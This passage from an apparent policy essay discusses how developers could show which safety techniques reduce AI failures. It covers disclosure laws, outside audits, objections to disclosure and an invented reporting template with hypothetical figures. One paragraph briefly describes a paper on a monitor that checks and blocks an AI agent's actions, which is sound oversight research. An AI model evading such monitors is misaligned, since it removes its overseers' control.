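Public recipes and data also let researchers test new combinations of the two. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Researchers could combine each year's safety data with each year's post-training method in the same way. But the results would describe small open models, which may lack whatever made the commercial ones safer. Parikh, for instance,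 found that four open recipes showed no trace of the resistance to "right?" seen in recent commercial models.

Some companies have started to volunteer more information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computation. These figures are about the speed of development, and they don't show which safety techniques each model had.

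### What the rules demand

A rule can require a developer to describe its safeguards, to test the finished product, or to show that a particular safeguard has an effect. Current rules require a lot of description and some testing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they apply safeguards and how they use outsiders to assess whether those safeguards work. A company can comply without testing a model with one safeguard removed or publishing how much any safeguard helps. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, which should discourage companies from making up a safeguard's effect. But it defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so ordinary hallucination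 and flattery are outside its scope.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Incident reports help to count failures, but they can't show what prevented other failures.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring proof. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most capable models, they promise safeguards that hold up under pressure such as jailbreaking, and they explain to the EU's AI Office how the safeguards meet this standard and what their limitations are. The Act itself requires companies to document their training methods and computation, and regulators can demand this documentation.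 These disclosures cover part of the second and fifth rows of the table, though the public mostly would not see them. A company can also meet the safeguard standard by attacking the finished model with every safeguard in place, which can show that the safeguards are strong enough together but not what each one adds.

The newest measures involve outside auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

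How much these audits help with attribution depends on what auditors must check. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework without knowing which technique lowered the failure rate. The federal standards are still to come, so they could require more. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who believes that discussing loss as a measure can further the White House agreement's goals. For anyone interested in safeguards, it would be more useful to add with-and-without comparisons.

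No regulator has made attribution a priority, because a regulator can decide whether a product is safe enough without knowing how much each safeguard contributes. That knowledge matters when a regulator wants to require one technique across the industry, or when a company wants to drop one that slows its product down.

Developers required to show that a safeguard works could follow the format of *Implementing and Evaluating a Basic Per-Action Monitor for Safer Evals* (Haskins, Saurous and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions and can block them. It sets out the claims that must be true for the monitor to be effective, the evidence for each claim, and the remaining gaps. An auditor could ask for the same three things about any technique that a company credits with an improvement.

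### Developers' objections and the replies

Companies most readily object that disclosure helps competitors. Pachocki concedes that the loss record gives rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because loss shows rivals how well OpenAI is doing but not how it got there, whereas comparing results with and without a technique would reveal which technique to copy. If the technique makes models safer, the public benefits when rivals copy it, but the company that paid for the research may not welcome the copying.

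Companies could instead show the evidence to auditors in confidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent trial of this arrangement. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and kept the right to redact anything not already public, while METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which it described as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

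According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Confidential access is least satisfying for such evidence, because readers would want to weigh it themselves rather than take an auditor's word for it, as they reasonably can when the evidence is clear. A second auditor with the same access would help, since agreement between two independent groups is stronger evidence than one group's conclusion. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

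The risk of misuse is a serious objection to disclosing details of jailbreak defenses, but a weak one to disclosing how a developer reduced hallucination. A company can avoid helping attackers by publishing the size of a defense's effect and withholding the method. It can also let approved testers query the unprotected model without giving them its weights. However, few people can then check the result, and the company chooses them.

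Cost matters most for pretraining techniques, because each arm of an ablation is a full training run. The usual reply is to run the ablation on smaller models, but the results can mislead when a technique's effect depends on scale, as Rathi and Radford found it does for data filtering. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run with 100,000 times as much computation.

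Running the ablation at three or four model sizes would show whether the effect grows, shrinks or stays the same as models get larger. A developer could then extrapolate the trend to its largest model and say how far beyond the tested sizes that is. The extrapolation would still be a guess for techniques that only begin to work at the largest sizes.

Companies also worry that extra experiments would delay releases. For post-training techniques, they can save the checkpoint and train the version without the technique after launch. Publishing the result later, for example a year after release, would also protect trade secrets, because year-old methods are less useful to competitors. But the delay would make the result less useful to everyone else, because customers and regulators will have made their decisions by then, and the company may have retired the model before anyone could check the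 result. A fixed publication date would be more useful if the company also promised to keep the model available for some time afterward.

Developers could also pool their results. Each would report a technique's effect to a trusted organization, which would publish only the average. If few developers took part, each could still learn something about the others' results. Suppose five companies report reductions of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, for an average of 6. The company that reported 10 can work out that the other four averaged 5. The average would also hide that the technique worked five times as well at one company as at another, and a company deciding whether to adopt it would most want to know about that variation. Pooling also requires every company to use the same test and the same definition of a failure, which they rarely do now.

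### A one-page reporting template

The form below shows what an invented company might report about an invented technique called claim checking. With this technique, the model loses reward during reinforcement learning for every claim in its answer that a reference text contradicts. The company's new model, B3, replaces B2.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure and test | Wrong answers as a share of 2,000 short factual questions, half of them never published |
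| Change between releases | 38% for B2, 21% for B3, both tested in the same week without search |
| Other changes in this release | Three times as much training computation, newer pretraining data, more preference training |
| Results by training stage (B3) | 41% after fine-tuning, 33% after preference training, 21% after reinforcement learning |
| With and without, small model | 28% with, 35% without; three runs each; difference 7 points (95% interval 4.7 to 9.3) |
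| With and without, B3 | 21% with, 27% without; one run each from the same checkpoint; margin of error about 4 points if B3 varies between runs as much as the small model |
| Right answers and abstentions (B3) | 51% right and 28% abstained with; 52% right and 21% abstained without |
| With search on (B3) | 9% wrong with, 11% without |
| Overlap with the test | Exact copies of 8 questions found and removed; no search for paraphrases |
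| Effects on other failures | No change in how often B3 gives in to an objection; jailbreaks not tested |
| Versions that failed | Two with larger penalties, which made the model decline more than half of all questions |
| Use | None of the company's queries in March, 60% in September; two-thirds of those with search on |
| Later checks | B2, B3 and the version of B3 without claim checking available to outside testers for three years |

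The company could truthfully announce that B3's rate of wrong answers is 17 percentage points lower than B2's. But comparing the model with and without claim checking shows that the technique accounts for only 6 of those points. The results by stage would have suggested 12, because the rest of the reinforcement learning stage also reduced errors. Claim checking works by making the model decline more questions. The share it declines rises by 7 points, while the share it answers correctly falls only slightly.

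The benefit to users is smaller still, since search already prevents many of the same errors. By September, 40% of the company's queries went to models with both claim checking and search, where the technique saves 2 points, and 20% went to models with claim checking alone, where it saves 6. If users' questions resemble those in the test, the reduction in the company's average error rate is:

0.40 × 2 + 0.20 × 6 = 2 points

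If the company handles a quarter of the industry's queries and nobody else uses claim checking, the technique has lowered the industry's error rate by half a point.
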